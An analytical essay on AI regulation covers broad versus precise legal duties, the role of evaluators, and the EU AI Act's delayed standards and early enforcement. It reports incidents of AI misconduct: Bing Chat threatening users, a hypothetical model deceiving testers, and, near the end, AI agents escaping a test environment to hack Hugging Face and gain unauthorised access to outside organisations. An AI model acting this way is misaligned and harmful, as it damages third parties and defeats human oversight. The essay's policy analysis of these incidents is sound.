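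Casper and colleagues argue that waiting for evidence is risky because the companies that regulation would affect control much of it. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so outside researchers could not learn from the incident. Casper and colleagues also note that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies delayed regulation for years by calling for more research. They accuse a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy of failing to disclose that five of its seventeen authors had industry ties. The two sides may be closer than this accusation suggests, since Bommasani, the article's lead author, was also a lead writer of the California report, which recommended laws that generate evidence.

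A duty to document dangers could also change how companies behave. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put safety concerns in writing, because an engineer's email about a design flaw can help a plaintiff win a lawsuit. If the law requires a record, leaving a danger out is no longer safe, and a company that has recorded a danger has a strong reason to fix it before someone gets hurt. Casper and colleagues would also let courts compare a developer's records with those of its competitors. These comparisons could gradually establish what a broad duty requires. If four of five developers test for a danger before release, the fifth would struggle to argue that skipping the test was reasonable, although the comparison wouldn't help if all five were careless.

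The case for putting broad duties first also fails if companies respond by testing less. A developer that must record every danger it finds can record fewer by running fewer tests, unless the law also requires testing. Even a company that does test can report the results in a form nobody can use. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, warned the California working group in 2025 that vague demands for transparency lead to token disclosures. If a company reports only that a model's risk is "low" or "medium", outsiders cannot check how it reached that rating. CDT asked for enough scientific detail for independent experts to repeat the tests. A broad duty to disclose therefore needs some precise requirements from the start.

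Supporters of early duties also argue that legislators and evaluators are waiting for each other. Legislators hesitate to require tests that do not exist, and evaluators have little reason to agree on common tests until a law requires them. A broad legal duty to test could break this deadlock by creating demand before the methods are ready. Aviation offers some support, since Congress regulated flying while engineers were still developing their methods.

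*The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) gives a more recent example. In 2023 seven leading AI companies promised to carry out red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, but the commitments did not define the term. That October, President Biden issued an executive order directing NIST to develop guidance. About a year later, the US AI Safety Institute created a taskforce that brought together experts from several agencies to test models for national security risks. Officials had asked for the tests before anyone had settled what they should consist of. But creating a taskforce does not prove that the tests improved, and Ho and colleagues doubt that these arrangements will last.

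Ho and colleagues also describe what can happen when testing isn't required. A prominent law school nearly signed a licence for a new AI product that would have forbidden the school to "test or review" the system. The school, which had its own experts in AI governance, negotiated the clause out at the last minute. A federal agency could not have accepted such a clause for an important system, because White House guidance requires agencies to monitor and evaluate the AI they use.

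Evaluation can, however, make progress without legal pressure. Britain's institute developed its hacking challenges and volunteer studies although no British law obliged companies to take part. Voluntary disclosure also improved. CDT cites an index of 100 transparency measures, of which developers met an average of 37 in October 2023 and 58 in May 2024. But some companies later disclosed less as competition grew, and Google released models without the reports it had promised in 2023. Legal duties may therefore matter most for keeping companies from abandoning progress they have already made.

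### Duties that stay empty

Opponents of broad duties reply that such duties burden small companies more than large ones. In the invented example above, working out what the duty requires costs $1.1 million per model. That is 10% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $11 million, and 0.01% for one that takes in $11 billion. A precise rule can also burden small companies if it requires expensive tests, but they can find out what it requires without hiring a team of lawyers. SB 53 reduces this problem by reserving its heaviest duties for companies with revenue above $500 million, but smaller developers of advanced models still have to publish reports and decide what the undefined terms mean. The largest companies also have a head start because, according to Brookings, much of the law requires practices they already claim to follow.

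Established companies may even prefer a law to stay unclear. Diver describes how the US Federal Communications Commission awarded television licences under criteria that stayed obscure for thirty years. In 1969 it cost about $250,000 just to prepare an application for a licence in a major market. Challengers had to spend that money with little idea of how the commission would decide, and the commission held only 17 hearings comparing rival applicants between 1961 and 1978. The three big networks opposed clearer criteria, and Diver thought it very plausible that the vagueness lasted because it protected existing stations from competition. The parallel with AI is limited because a new developer in California doesn't need a licence, so uncertainty about SB 53 can raise its costs but cannot keep it out of the market.

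Management-based regulation also gives companies a reason to promise little. Schwab (2026), in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, makes this criticism of New York's law, which penalises developers that break their own frameworks. If one company promises ten safeguards and delivers nine, while another promises two and delivers both, only the first has broken the law, although it is probably safer. Because checking compliance would never expose this problem, Schwab wants independent assessors to judge whether a framework is good enough, but admits that no authoritative criteria exist for doing so.

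A more basic objection is that nobody may ever make the broad duty precise. Legislators avoid a difficult argument by using open language, which companies, courts and regulators must then interpret. Diver expected poorly drafted rules to improve if the people they hurt complained effectively, but organised groups complain more effectively than scattered ones. Airline pilots fought the age limit for years, while the passengers it was meant to protect stayed silent. AI developers can likewise tell legislators exactly which requirements are inconvenient, but the future victims of an AI disaster do not yet know that they will be affected.

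The delay can be expensive even if no disaster occurs. If the broad duty from the earlier example went five years without becoming any clearer, while companies released 60 models, it would cost $67 million in total. A precise rule would cost $62 million if it were rewritten every year, or $112 million if it were rewritten every six months. A broad duty is therefore sensible while the technology is changing quickly, but it becomes a poor choice if the technology stabilizes and the duty is still unclear.

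SB 53 has few ways to become clearer. An earlier version would have let the Attorney General write rules to define its terms, but the final version instead has the Department of Technology recommend amendments to the legislature. Outsiders cannot sue a developer for failing to publish a framework or report an incident, so courts will interpret those duties only if the Attorney General brings a case. Wiener has predicted that requirements for third-party audits could return under the state's next governor. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that Newsom signed two laws on independent AI auditors in September 2026.

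Other legislatures have named someone to supply the missing detail. The EU gave much of the job to technical standards bodies. New York's law created an office with the power to make rules, though Schwab believes the office lacks the necessary expertise. She proposes that the state require independent assessments now and have the office write the criteria later. Developers would know that they would be assessed before they knew what the assessment would measure, and the office would have to finish the criteria before the first assessment.

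## The case against letting evaluators set the terms

When a law sets only a broad duty, someone other than legislators has to decide what companies must do. In AI, evaluators tend to decide this, because a test score is often the most concrete evidence a regulator or court has. Critics accept that evaluators know more about AI than legislators do. They object that by designing the tests, evaluators may also end up choosing which harms the law covers and how much harm it tolerates, without any authority from voters.

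### Tests that pass for technical standards

A technical standard usually comes out of a long negotiation. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) uses NIST's definition of a standard as an agreed way to carry out a technical process, which experts develop and a recognised professional body typically approves. The International Organization for Standardization, for example, has voting procedures, rules for balancing the interests of those involved, and policies for dealing with objections. These procedures give people who dislike the result a reason to accept it.

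In other industries, evaluators check products against a standard that already exists. Abdu and Jacobs argue that this order is reversed in AI. A company or research group releases a test, often designed with little outside consultation, and companies and officials then describe it in language borrowed from standard-setting, which gives it the authority of an agreed standard even though there was no such agreement. Since nobody has settled which test is right for which purpose, a company can pick one that its model passes.

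On this account, letting evaluators set the terms shifts power from legislators and regulators to the designers of tests, who often work for the companies that sell the models. It also shifts power from specialists in the harm itself, such as civil rights or privacy experts, to AI specialists. OpenAI, for instance, lists child safety, bias and elections among the areas its safety work covers, and presents evaluation as central to that work. But an engineer who can count stereotyped sentences does not necessarily know which stereotypes cause people to lose or be denied jobs.

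Abdu and Jacobs rely mostly on what companies and officials have written. They document the rhetoric well, but they do not follow a law from draft to enactment to see whether the rhetoric changed it. Their reading of Amodei's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee is also debatable. He said that AI testing was far less developed than testing for aircraft and cars, and asked for funding for measurement. They treat this as an argument for delaying regulation, but in the passage they quote, Amodei wants the money so that a testing regime will work. He now supports mandatory tests.

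### How a test can shape a law

Harms that evaluators can already measure are easier to legislate against. A legislator who wants to limit AI-assisted hacking can point to existing tests, but a colleague worried about slower harms has no similar evidence. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that AI policy overlooks addiction and deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practising. Both would take months or years to appear, so a two-week pre-release test would miss them. Jasanoff (2003), in *Technologies of Humility*, found the same bias towards well-defined, short-term dangers in older methods of predicting risk. For example, toxicologists kept refining their techniques for assessing chemicals one at a time, although people normally encounter many together.

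Legislators can act before evaluators have built the relevant tests. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions, none of which covered abilities central to losing control of AI, such as evading human oversight or self-replication. The paper criticizes benchmarks for failing to measure what rules like the EU's AI Act require, so in this case the legal requirements came before adequate tests. In 2025, the US Congress also passed a law against publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated fakes. That law applies to publishers and online platforms, so it needed no test of a model. A missing test matters most when legislators want to regulate the model itself.

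Once a legislature has chosen a harm to regulate, it may need a way to measure it, and the easiest measure to adopt is one that evaluators already use. RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used benchmark, gives a model the beginnings of sentences and measures how offensive its continuations are. The scores come from Perspective, a tool built by a unit of Google. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes how this became the accepted way to measure toxicity despite known biases. If a law had set its limit as a Perspective score, Google would in effect have defined toxicity for its competitors while being subject to the law itself. The law would also soon need rewriting, because Perspective is due to close.

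A metric can also hide a dispute about values. Suppose a law requires a public-information chatbot to answer 90% of test questions correctly. The test has 900 questions in English and 100 in Spanish, and the chatbot gets 95% of the English ones and 60% of the Spanish ones right. Its overall score is 91.5%, so it passes. If the two languages counted equally, it would score 77.5% and fail. Someone has to decide whether to weight the languages equally or by their share of the questions. If an evaluator decides this while writing the scoring software, legislators may never learn that there was a choice. This sort of imbalance is plausible, since Branford and Kraft cite a review of 20 question-answering data sets, several of which had too many questions about men and about Western places.

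Regulators also depend on information that other people select. Von Knebel describes two ways this can lead to capture, in which a public body's decisions shift towards the interests or outlook of those it oversees. In information capture, companies overwhelm officials with complex material or share only the evidence that helps them. In cultural capture, officials come to see industry experts as members of their own group, defer to their status, or become loyal to them through long acquaintance. Reuel and colleagues, who want more technical experts in government, list cultural capture among the risks of their own proposal because industry shapes so much of AI research.

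The EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which wrote ethics guidelines before the AI Act, had only four ethicists among its 52 members. According to von Knebel, the group dropped proposed "red lines" on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens in favour of what industry representatives called a "positive vision". The members were not mainly evaluators, so the case shows the risk of an unbalanced expert panel rather than of testing.

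*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found less capture than this would suggest. It analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. Companies do not seem to have used these consultations to overwhelm officials with technical evidence. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Businesses were also no more likely than other groups to cite their own work.

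However, citation counts can miss the most important ways companies influence officials. A company that describes an unpublished internal test cites nothing, and officials cannot check the claim. Companies can also reach officials through lobbying, congressional testimony and the press, where Tran and colleagues say industry has an enormous advantage.

### Questions that science cannot settle

Some of the questions that regulators ask evaluators have no scientific answer. The physicist Alvin Weinberg, in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), called a question trans-scientific if people can state it in the language of science but science cannot answer it.

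His best-known example concerned radiation. In experiments on mice, a dose of 30 roentgens doubled the natural rate of mutation. The yearly limit for the public at the time was close to 150 millirems, about a two-hundredth of that dose. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems would raise the mutation rate by half a percent. Confirming that increase directly, at the usual 95% confidence level, would take about eight billion mice. Regulators still had to set a limit, so they had to rely on an assumption about low doses that nobody could check.

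Weinberg's second example was a catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers could combine the failure rates of individual parts to estimate the odds at perhaps one in ten million per reactor per year. But they could not prove that they had thought of every way a reactor might fail, and checking the estimate by experience would mean running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years.

AI evaluators are better off in one respect, because they can copy a model and run it repeatedly. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in a million uses, they need about three million independent runs without a failure. That may be feasible if software can score the runs, but not if each one needs a human volunteer. Weinberg's other difficulty remains either way, since testers would learn little from the three million runs about situations they did not think to include.

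Some trans-scientific questions would remain however much money evaluators had. Weinberg thought social science could predict the average behaviour of large groups but not what a particular person would do, and one person may be enough to misuse a dangerous model. He also counted questions about what is valuable as trans-scientific, and no measurement can answer those. A letter in reply, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that he had mixed questions science can never answer with those it cannot answer yet. The distinction matters for AI law because it makes sense to fund research on how often a model deceives its users, but no research will determine how much deception a society should tolerate.

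Weinberg wanted scientists to say openly where their science ends. Experts could then question each other about the disputed facts in formal hearings, and politics could deal with questions of value. He did not think this would make the results worse. He gave public debate part of the credit for American reactors having more safety systems than Soviet ones, some of which lacked containment shells. But he also thought such debate made remote dangers sound likely.

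Sheila Jasanoff, who studies how governments use scientific advice, doubts that technical assessment can be cleanly separated from policy. *Judgment Under Siege* (Jasanoff, 2005) discusses an influential 1983 report by the US National Research Council, which defined risk assessment as purely technical and separate from deciding what to do about the risk. But the report's own background studies had found value judgements in the assessments too. To judge whether a chemical might cause cancer, US agencies assumed that no dose was safe and that humans were as sensitive as the most sensitive test animal. Industry called these assumptions unscientific. More permissive assumptions would have been no better proven, and if they were wrong, the public would have suffered rather than the manufacturer.

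Jasanoff concluded from her study of advisory committees that they worked best when members negotiated the technical and moral questions together and remained answerable to the people affected. This conflicts with Weinberg's plan to finish the science first, and with Wallach and colleagues' proposal to debate a definition separately from the instrument that measures it. Separation works if evaluators can find all the value judgements in a test and hand them over to officials. They could do so in the chatbot example, because the weighting of the two languages is easy to explain. Judgements hidden in thousands of marking decisions are harder to hand over, so officials and affected groups would need to be involved while evaluators build the test.

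Calling a question "scientific" or "political" can be a bid for power. *Contested Boundaries in Policy-Relevant Science*, an earlier article by Jasanoff, describes how scientists, officials and interest groups compete over who gets to interpret the evidence. Politicians can use these labels to gain power too, not just experts. In 2003 the White House budget office, citing quality, proposed supervising outside reviews of the science behind major regulations. Its first draft treated experts funded by the agencies as possibly biased, but not experts funded by companies. Jasanoff argues that the talk of good science concealed a transfer of control from the agencies to the White House.

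### When evaluators become political

Evaluators can lose their reputation for neutrality even if their tests are sound. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written when OpenAI's o1 was a leading model, Leicht supports evaluations as a policy tool but expects them to run into political trouble. Many prominent evaluation groups share funders with the policy organisations that lobby for mandatory evaluations, so opponents can accuse the advocates of creating work for their allies. During the debate over California's SB 1047, Dan Hendrycks was involved in both drafting the bill and Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations. Leicht reports that the overlap was eventually resolved, but thinks it reduced support for the bill.

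Leicht also thinks evaluators get publicity for the wrong findings. The finding that a model "can" deceive its users makes almost as good a headline if the model does so in 1% of trials as in 50%, so evaluators have little incentive to find out how often it happens. Developers may even welcome a frightening result, because it makes their product look powerful.

Each side can then interpret the result differently. Leicht compares this to the drawing that some people see as a rabbit and others as a duck. Suppose a model deceives its testers in 30 of 100 trials when they tell it to reach its goal at any cost, and in none of 100 trials when they don't. Supporters of regulation will say that the model can deceive people, and opponents will say that the testers prompted it to. More trials would not settle the disagreement. A law that banned models "that deceive users" would therefore be vague.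 Drafters can prevent this by stating which instructions count, but they must first decide how responsible a developer should be for what users ask a model to do.

Leicht's last worry is that people will learn to ignore evaluators' warnings if companies release models despite them and no disaster follows. Evaluators could reduce this problem by stating whether a finding concerns the current model or only the direction of progress, and by recommending an action, from "do not release" to "release without limits". Someone else could make the recommendation if evaluators feel it exceeds their role. Findings have since had more effect, as with the precautionary safeguards of 2025, but developers adopted those by choice.

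Some campaigners who want governments to halt work on superhuman AI argue that evaluation does harm by making companies look responsible. A test only protects the public if someone must act when a model fails it, and few laws require that. Companies can still advertise their cooperation with outside testers, and testers who depend on companies for access have reason to hold back criticism. Most fundamentally, the campaigners object that a developer may go ahead unless somebody shows that the model is dangerous, even though evaluators admit that they cannot show a model to be safe. The campaigners would put the burden of proof on the developer, who would have to prove safety first.

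Defenders of evaluation answer that governments rarely impose such a burden all at once. The United States waited until 1962 to require drug makers to prove that their products worked, after decades of weaker laws and a public scandal. Reversing the burden would still require evaluators, because someone would have to decide what counts as proof. The campaigners have a stronger argument when they say that a test should not reassure anyone if its results have no consequences.

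### What regulators lose without their own experts

Keeping technical experts at a distance does not make a regulator independent. Von Knebel points out that agencies short of staff and money rely more on the companies they oversee, because they cannot check claims or find other advice. In his account, independence comes from having enough in-house expertise to disagree. Jasanoff gives an example of what happens without that expertise. Governments often leave safety studies to the manufacturer, and regulators learned how little anyone knew about the long-term effects of many hazardous chemicals only after accidents had exposed people to them.

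Hiring experts from industry carries risks, though the evidence is mixed. Von Knebel cites research that found commissioners who later took industry jobs became friendlier to industry in their final year in office. Other studies found that companies often prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average, which would give officials a reason to be strict.

Defenders also say that evaluators helped get AI laws passed. Legislators may find it easier to require an existing test than one that nobody has designed, and evaluators such as Apollo Research have briefed officials. But briefing officials does not prove influence. If evaluators had been setting the terms of SB 53, the law would probably have included mandatory outside audits.

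### How to tell who chose the harms

A law that matches evaluators' interests does not prove that they shaped it. Tran and colleagues, following the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, make this point about capture in general, since officials may have had their own reasons to want a rule that suits one group. SB 53 concentrates on catastrophic risks, which several leading evaluators also study, but legislators may have found catastrophes more frightening than other harms.

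Comparing harms that have a test with harms that don't could mislead in the same way. In an invented example, a researcher finds that legislatures have regulated 13 of the 20 harms that have a test, but only 7 of the 20 that don't.

| Public concern | Regulated, with a test | Regulated, without a test |
|---|---|---|
| High | 12 of 15 | 4 of 5 |
| Low | 1 of 5 | 3 of 15 |
| All harms | 13 of 20 | 7 of 20 |

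Legislatures regulated 80% of the harms that worried the public and 20% of the others, whether or not a test existed. Having a test only seems to matter a great deal because evaluators had built more tests for the harms people already worried about. Correcting for public worry could also mislead, because an alarming test result may have caused the worry, so the researcher would need to know which came first.

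Timing would therefore be better evidence. If evaluators determine which harms legislators regulate, bills on a neglected harm should follow a new test for it, even where public concern and lobbying have not changed. Two legislatures with similar politics but different access to evaluators should regulate different harms. Early drafts and letters might also show a sponsor replacing an initial list of harms after meeting evaluators. Evidence that legislators usually name the harm first and then ask for a test would count against the theory.

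The second pattern has occurred in the United States. Abdu and Jacobs describe how the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The following month, President Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in the federal government, and the administration's AI plan called for evaluations to ensure that advanced models protect free speech and "American values". An elected government chose these priorities and told its evaluators what to measure; the priorities did not come from the evaluators' testing.

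## The EU AI Act: general requirements and late technical standards

The European Union's AI Act is the largest trial so far of a law that first names harms and then leaves most of the measurement to others. It covers hiring software and medical devices as well as the most capable chatbots. Legislators knew they could not write all the technical detail themselves, so they left it to standards bodies for some systems and to a voluntary code for others. The code came out about two months late, and the standards were so delayed that in 2026 legislators postponed the rules that depended on them.

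### Requirements that wait for standards

The Act sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. According to the law firm Cooley, these systems include stand-alone software for decisions in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement, and AI built into products with their own safety laws, such as toys and medical devices. Companies that provide these systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs and technical records, allow for human oversight, and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

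On its own, "appropriate" is vague. Suppose a program that screens job applications agrees with a panel of experienced recruiters on 88 of 100 applications. One evaluator passes the program because individual recruiters agree with the panel on only 85, while another fails it because rival programs agree on 92. Both accept the score, but they can't tell from the word "appropriate" which comparison to use.

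Harmonised standards are supposed to settle such disputes. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a technical standard for a requirement. Their committees negotiate a text, national members vote on it, and the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The law then presumes that a system built to the standard meets the requirement, as the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explains. This "presumption of conformity" covers only what the standard covers, according to the legal text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*. If a standard required providers to compare hiring programs with human recruiters, the two evaluators could agree on whether a provider had followed it.

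A provider may choose not to follow the standard and prove compliance in some other way. The EU has regulated products this way since the 1980s, and the method lets experts update the details without amending the law. It also leaves some value judgments to the committees, such as how many mistakes a hiring program may make. Until a standard exists, a company trying to comply has only the law's general wording to follow.

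Providers of some biometric systems, such as face recognition, may assess their own systems if they have applied harmonised standards. Without those standards, they must hire an outside assessment body, and governments were late in approving those bodies too.

### How the dates slipped

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, a year before legislators finished the Act, to deliver the standards by 30 April 2025. They missed that date. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the rules, and many did not. The Commission then missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

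In September 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, still opposed a postponement (Bertuzzi, *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*, 2025), but on 19 November the Commission proposed one. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, describes the proposal. The rules for stand-alone systems, due on 2 August 2026, would instead have started six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other aids were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027. Rules for AI inside products would have started twelve months after that confirmation, and no later than 2 August 2028.

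Parliament and the national governments preferred fixed dates, so they made those outer limits the start dates. They reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026. Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The vote is a poor measure of support for the delay alone, because the same text banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

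Fixed dates let companies plan, but they rule out an earlier start. Under the Commission's proposal, the stand-alone rules would have applied from July 2027 if it had confirmed the standards on 1 January. They will now apply from December, whether the standards are ready before then or late again.

Some effects of the delay will continue after it ends. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. According to the recitals of the European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), further copies of the same model are also exempt. A company that first sells a hiring program to private employers in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it unchanged without ever meeting the requirements.

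### Were the high-risk rules vague or onerous?

Legislators conceded that the Act's definition of "safety component" was unclear. AI that serves as a safety component of a product can count as high-risk, but according to the recitals, companies could not tell from the Act whether their systems qualified. Legislators fixed this through clearer drafting, which required no advance in evaluation. The new definition depends on the purpose the provider gives the system. For example, software that stops lift doors from closing on someone has a safety function. Software that only shortens the wait for a lift does not, and it will normally fall outside the high-risk rules if its failure would endanger nobody.

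It is harder to say whether the requirements were onerous. Niestadt reports that the Commission first put the maximum compliance cost for companies at €10,000 and later acknowledged that several costs could be higher. The Commission estimated that changing the timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. But it did no separate impact assessment, saying the amendments were "technical in nature", so it gave no estimate of the harm from waiting to compare with the savings.

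If each person wrongly rejected by a faulty hiring program lost €2,000 (an invented figure), between 34,000 and 102,000 extra wrongful rejections would cancel the saving. The rules may prevent far fewer or far more. Without an estimate of that number, the Commission could show that the rules were expensive but not that they were onerous.

The Commission hoped to save businesses €429.5 million a year. The largest saving, €222.75 million, was unrelated to standards and would come from removing a duty to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Legislators kept a weaker version, under which companies must take measures to support their employees' AI literacy. This probably costs less, but it is no clearer, because two evaluators could still disagree about whether a one-hour video is enough.

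### A precise threshold and an open duty

The Act treats general-purpose models separately and presumes that those trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations pose a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. Engineers can roughly estimate the number of operations by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the model's adjustable internal values) and the number of training tokens (pieces of text). By this estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters takes 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations on 15 trillion tokens, which is just under the threshold, and 1.02 × 10<sup>25</sup> on 17 trillion, which is just over it.

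The extra two trillion tokens don't suddenly make the model dangerous. The European Commission says the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies make and which cost tens of millions to train. Like Diver's age limit for pilots, the threshold sorts some cases wrongly, so the Act allows corrections in both directions. A provider can contest the classification with evidence about what its model can do (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, including after a warning from its scientific panel (DATUREX, *Classification of general-purpose AI models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*). The threshold is neither vague nor onerous, but anyone who disputes the result needs an evaluation, and the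 Act is much less precise about evaluations.

Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, argue that this makes evaluation a legal duty but leaves providers to work out what it involves while the methods are still in dispute. By itself, the requirement is vague, partly because "standardised" and "state of the art" conflict. People need years to agree on a standard protocol, while the best tests of AI can become outdated in months. If a developer uses a widely accepted test from two years ago, one evaluator could pass it for following a standard protocol and another could fail it for using an obsolete one.

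### What the Code of Practice added

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies some of the missing content. The Commission opened the drafting in September 2024 to nearly 1,000 participants, including AI developers, companies that build on their models, academics, civil society groups and national officials. Independent experts, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led four working groups and revised the text through three drafts. AI developers also had separate workshops with these experts, and campaigners complained that this gave the developers privileged access. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the 2 May deadline.

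The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs it agrees to identify the risks, decide in advance how much risk it would accept, test the model and report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. As in California, companies write much of the detail themselves, so two signatories could set different limits for the same risk and both follow the Code.

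Unlike SB 53, the Code commits signatories to having qualified independent evaluators test the model, in addition to their own staff, with two exceptions. A company can skip the outside test if its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process. It can also skip the test if it looked early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call lasting 20 working days, and failed to find one. The second exception could matter a great deal, given Freedman's estimate that only a few dozen evaluation organisations exist outside the AI companies. It means companies aren't required to use evaluators they can't find, but it also gives them an incentive not to search hard.

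The cost of evaluation is unlikely to be onerous for the largest developers. If a training run costs €40 million and an outside evaluation costs €1 million (both figures are invented), the evaluation adds 2.5% to the cost. The burden would be greater for a company that had cheaply adapted another developer's model, if the Act treated that company as the provider of a new model.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but the recitals of the amending law make clear that it does not give them a presumption of conformity, which only a harmonised standard can provide. Under Article 55, companies that follow neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission that they comply by "alternative adequate means".

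This weaker status leaves open whether providers must use outside testers. Virkkunen told reporters in November 2026 that the Act obliges providers of very capable models to use outside experts for testing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). But Article 55 requires evaluation and adversarial testing without saying that outsiders must do either. The explicit commitment to outside testing is in the Code, which is voluntary. A company that has not signed could argue that its own staff's tests are adequate, and the Commission would have to decide whether to accept that.

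### Why the standards came late

In the recitals, legislators attributed the postponement to the late arrival of standards, guidance and national authorities, and to the higher costs that would follow. They did not say that Europe had legislated before anyone had the necessary technical knowledge, though the postponement might give that impression.

A lack of technical methods probably explains part of the delay. Reuel and colleagues found no accepted way to turn fairness into a technical specification, and a committee can't easily standardise a method that nobody agrees on. But legislators postponed all the main high-risk requirements together, including the duties to keep logs and write technical documentation, which need no scientific breakthrough. If missing methods had been the main obstacle, legislators could have delayed only the requirements on bias and accuracy.

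The general-purpose rules also count against that explanation. Tests for catastrophic misuse are newer than tests of hiring software and also lacked a harmonised standard, yet the duty to perform them began on schedule in August 2025. The Act allowed a code of practice to substitute for the missing standard. The comparison is imperfect because the Code's safety chapter had to work for only a few wealthy developers, while the high-risk standards must work for many companies in very different industries. Still, it suggests that relying so heavily on one slow procedure was a problem for the high-risk rules.

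That procedure left almost no room for delay. A European standard commonly takes about three years to write, so the standards the Commission requested in May 2023 would have been ready around May 2026. That would have left less than three months to check them, publish the references and bring products into line. The committees also had to start from a draft law that legislators were still changing. Even committees with perfect technical knowledge would have struggled to finish in time.

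National authorities were also not ready, which explains some of the delay. Even with finished standards to guide companies, a country without a designated authority would have had nobody to enforce most of the high-risk rules. This part of the delay is not evidence about how well the Act was drafted.

The influence of lobbying is harder to assess. Hogan Lovells' *EU legislators agree to delay for high-risk AI rules* (2026) mentions both the lack of standards and "considerable geopolitical pressure" on the EU to lighten its rules for technology companies. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, asked for the fixed dates that legislators adopted, but the Commission's proposal already included those dates as outer limits. Legislators did not grant some other requests. Two telecommunications groups wanted the rules to wait until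 a year after the standards were in place. They also supported a plan to stop registering certain systems that providers judge not to be high-risk, but legislators kept a simplified form of registration.

The Commission's change of mind is better evidence of political pressure. The standards were already almost five months overdue when Virkkunen opposed a delay, so the missed deadline alone does not explain why the Commission proposed a delay two months later. It may have lost hope that the standards bodies would catch up, or given in to companies and foreign governments. Both explanations could be true, because lobbyists could accurately cite the late standards when arguing for a delay.

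Legislators were willing to act without standards when they cared enough about a harm. Their new ban on AI-generated sexual images covers some systems not designed to make them, unless the provider has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. No harmonised standard defines those words, so evaluators may well disagree about which safeguards are adequate. The ban still took effect on 2 December 2026, a year before the first postponed requirements.

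### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, order a company to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Later that month, the office sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Publication had been required for new models for a year, and the Commission had supplied a template. Evidently, companies can fail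 to meet fairly specific requirements too, at least when those requirements are not being enforced.

The first serious cases arose during testing. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. On 6 November the office asked for more information, including how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO, she added that companies sometimes did not know what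 their own agents were doing.

The Commission therefore depends heavily on what the companies notice and choose to tell it. Several civil society groups argued in an open letter, summarised by Uuk in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

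Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. On one reading, an agent that breaks out of a test falls under the exemption, however much damage it does. On the other, the escape is evidence that the company broke its Article 55 duty to assess and reduce its model's risks. Better evaluations would not fix this vagueness in the Act, because both sides can agree on what the agents did and still disagree about whether the exemption covers it.

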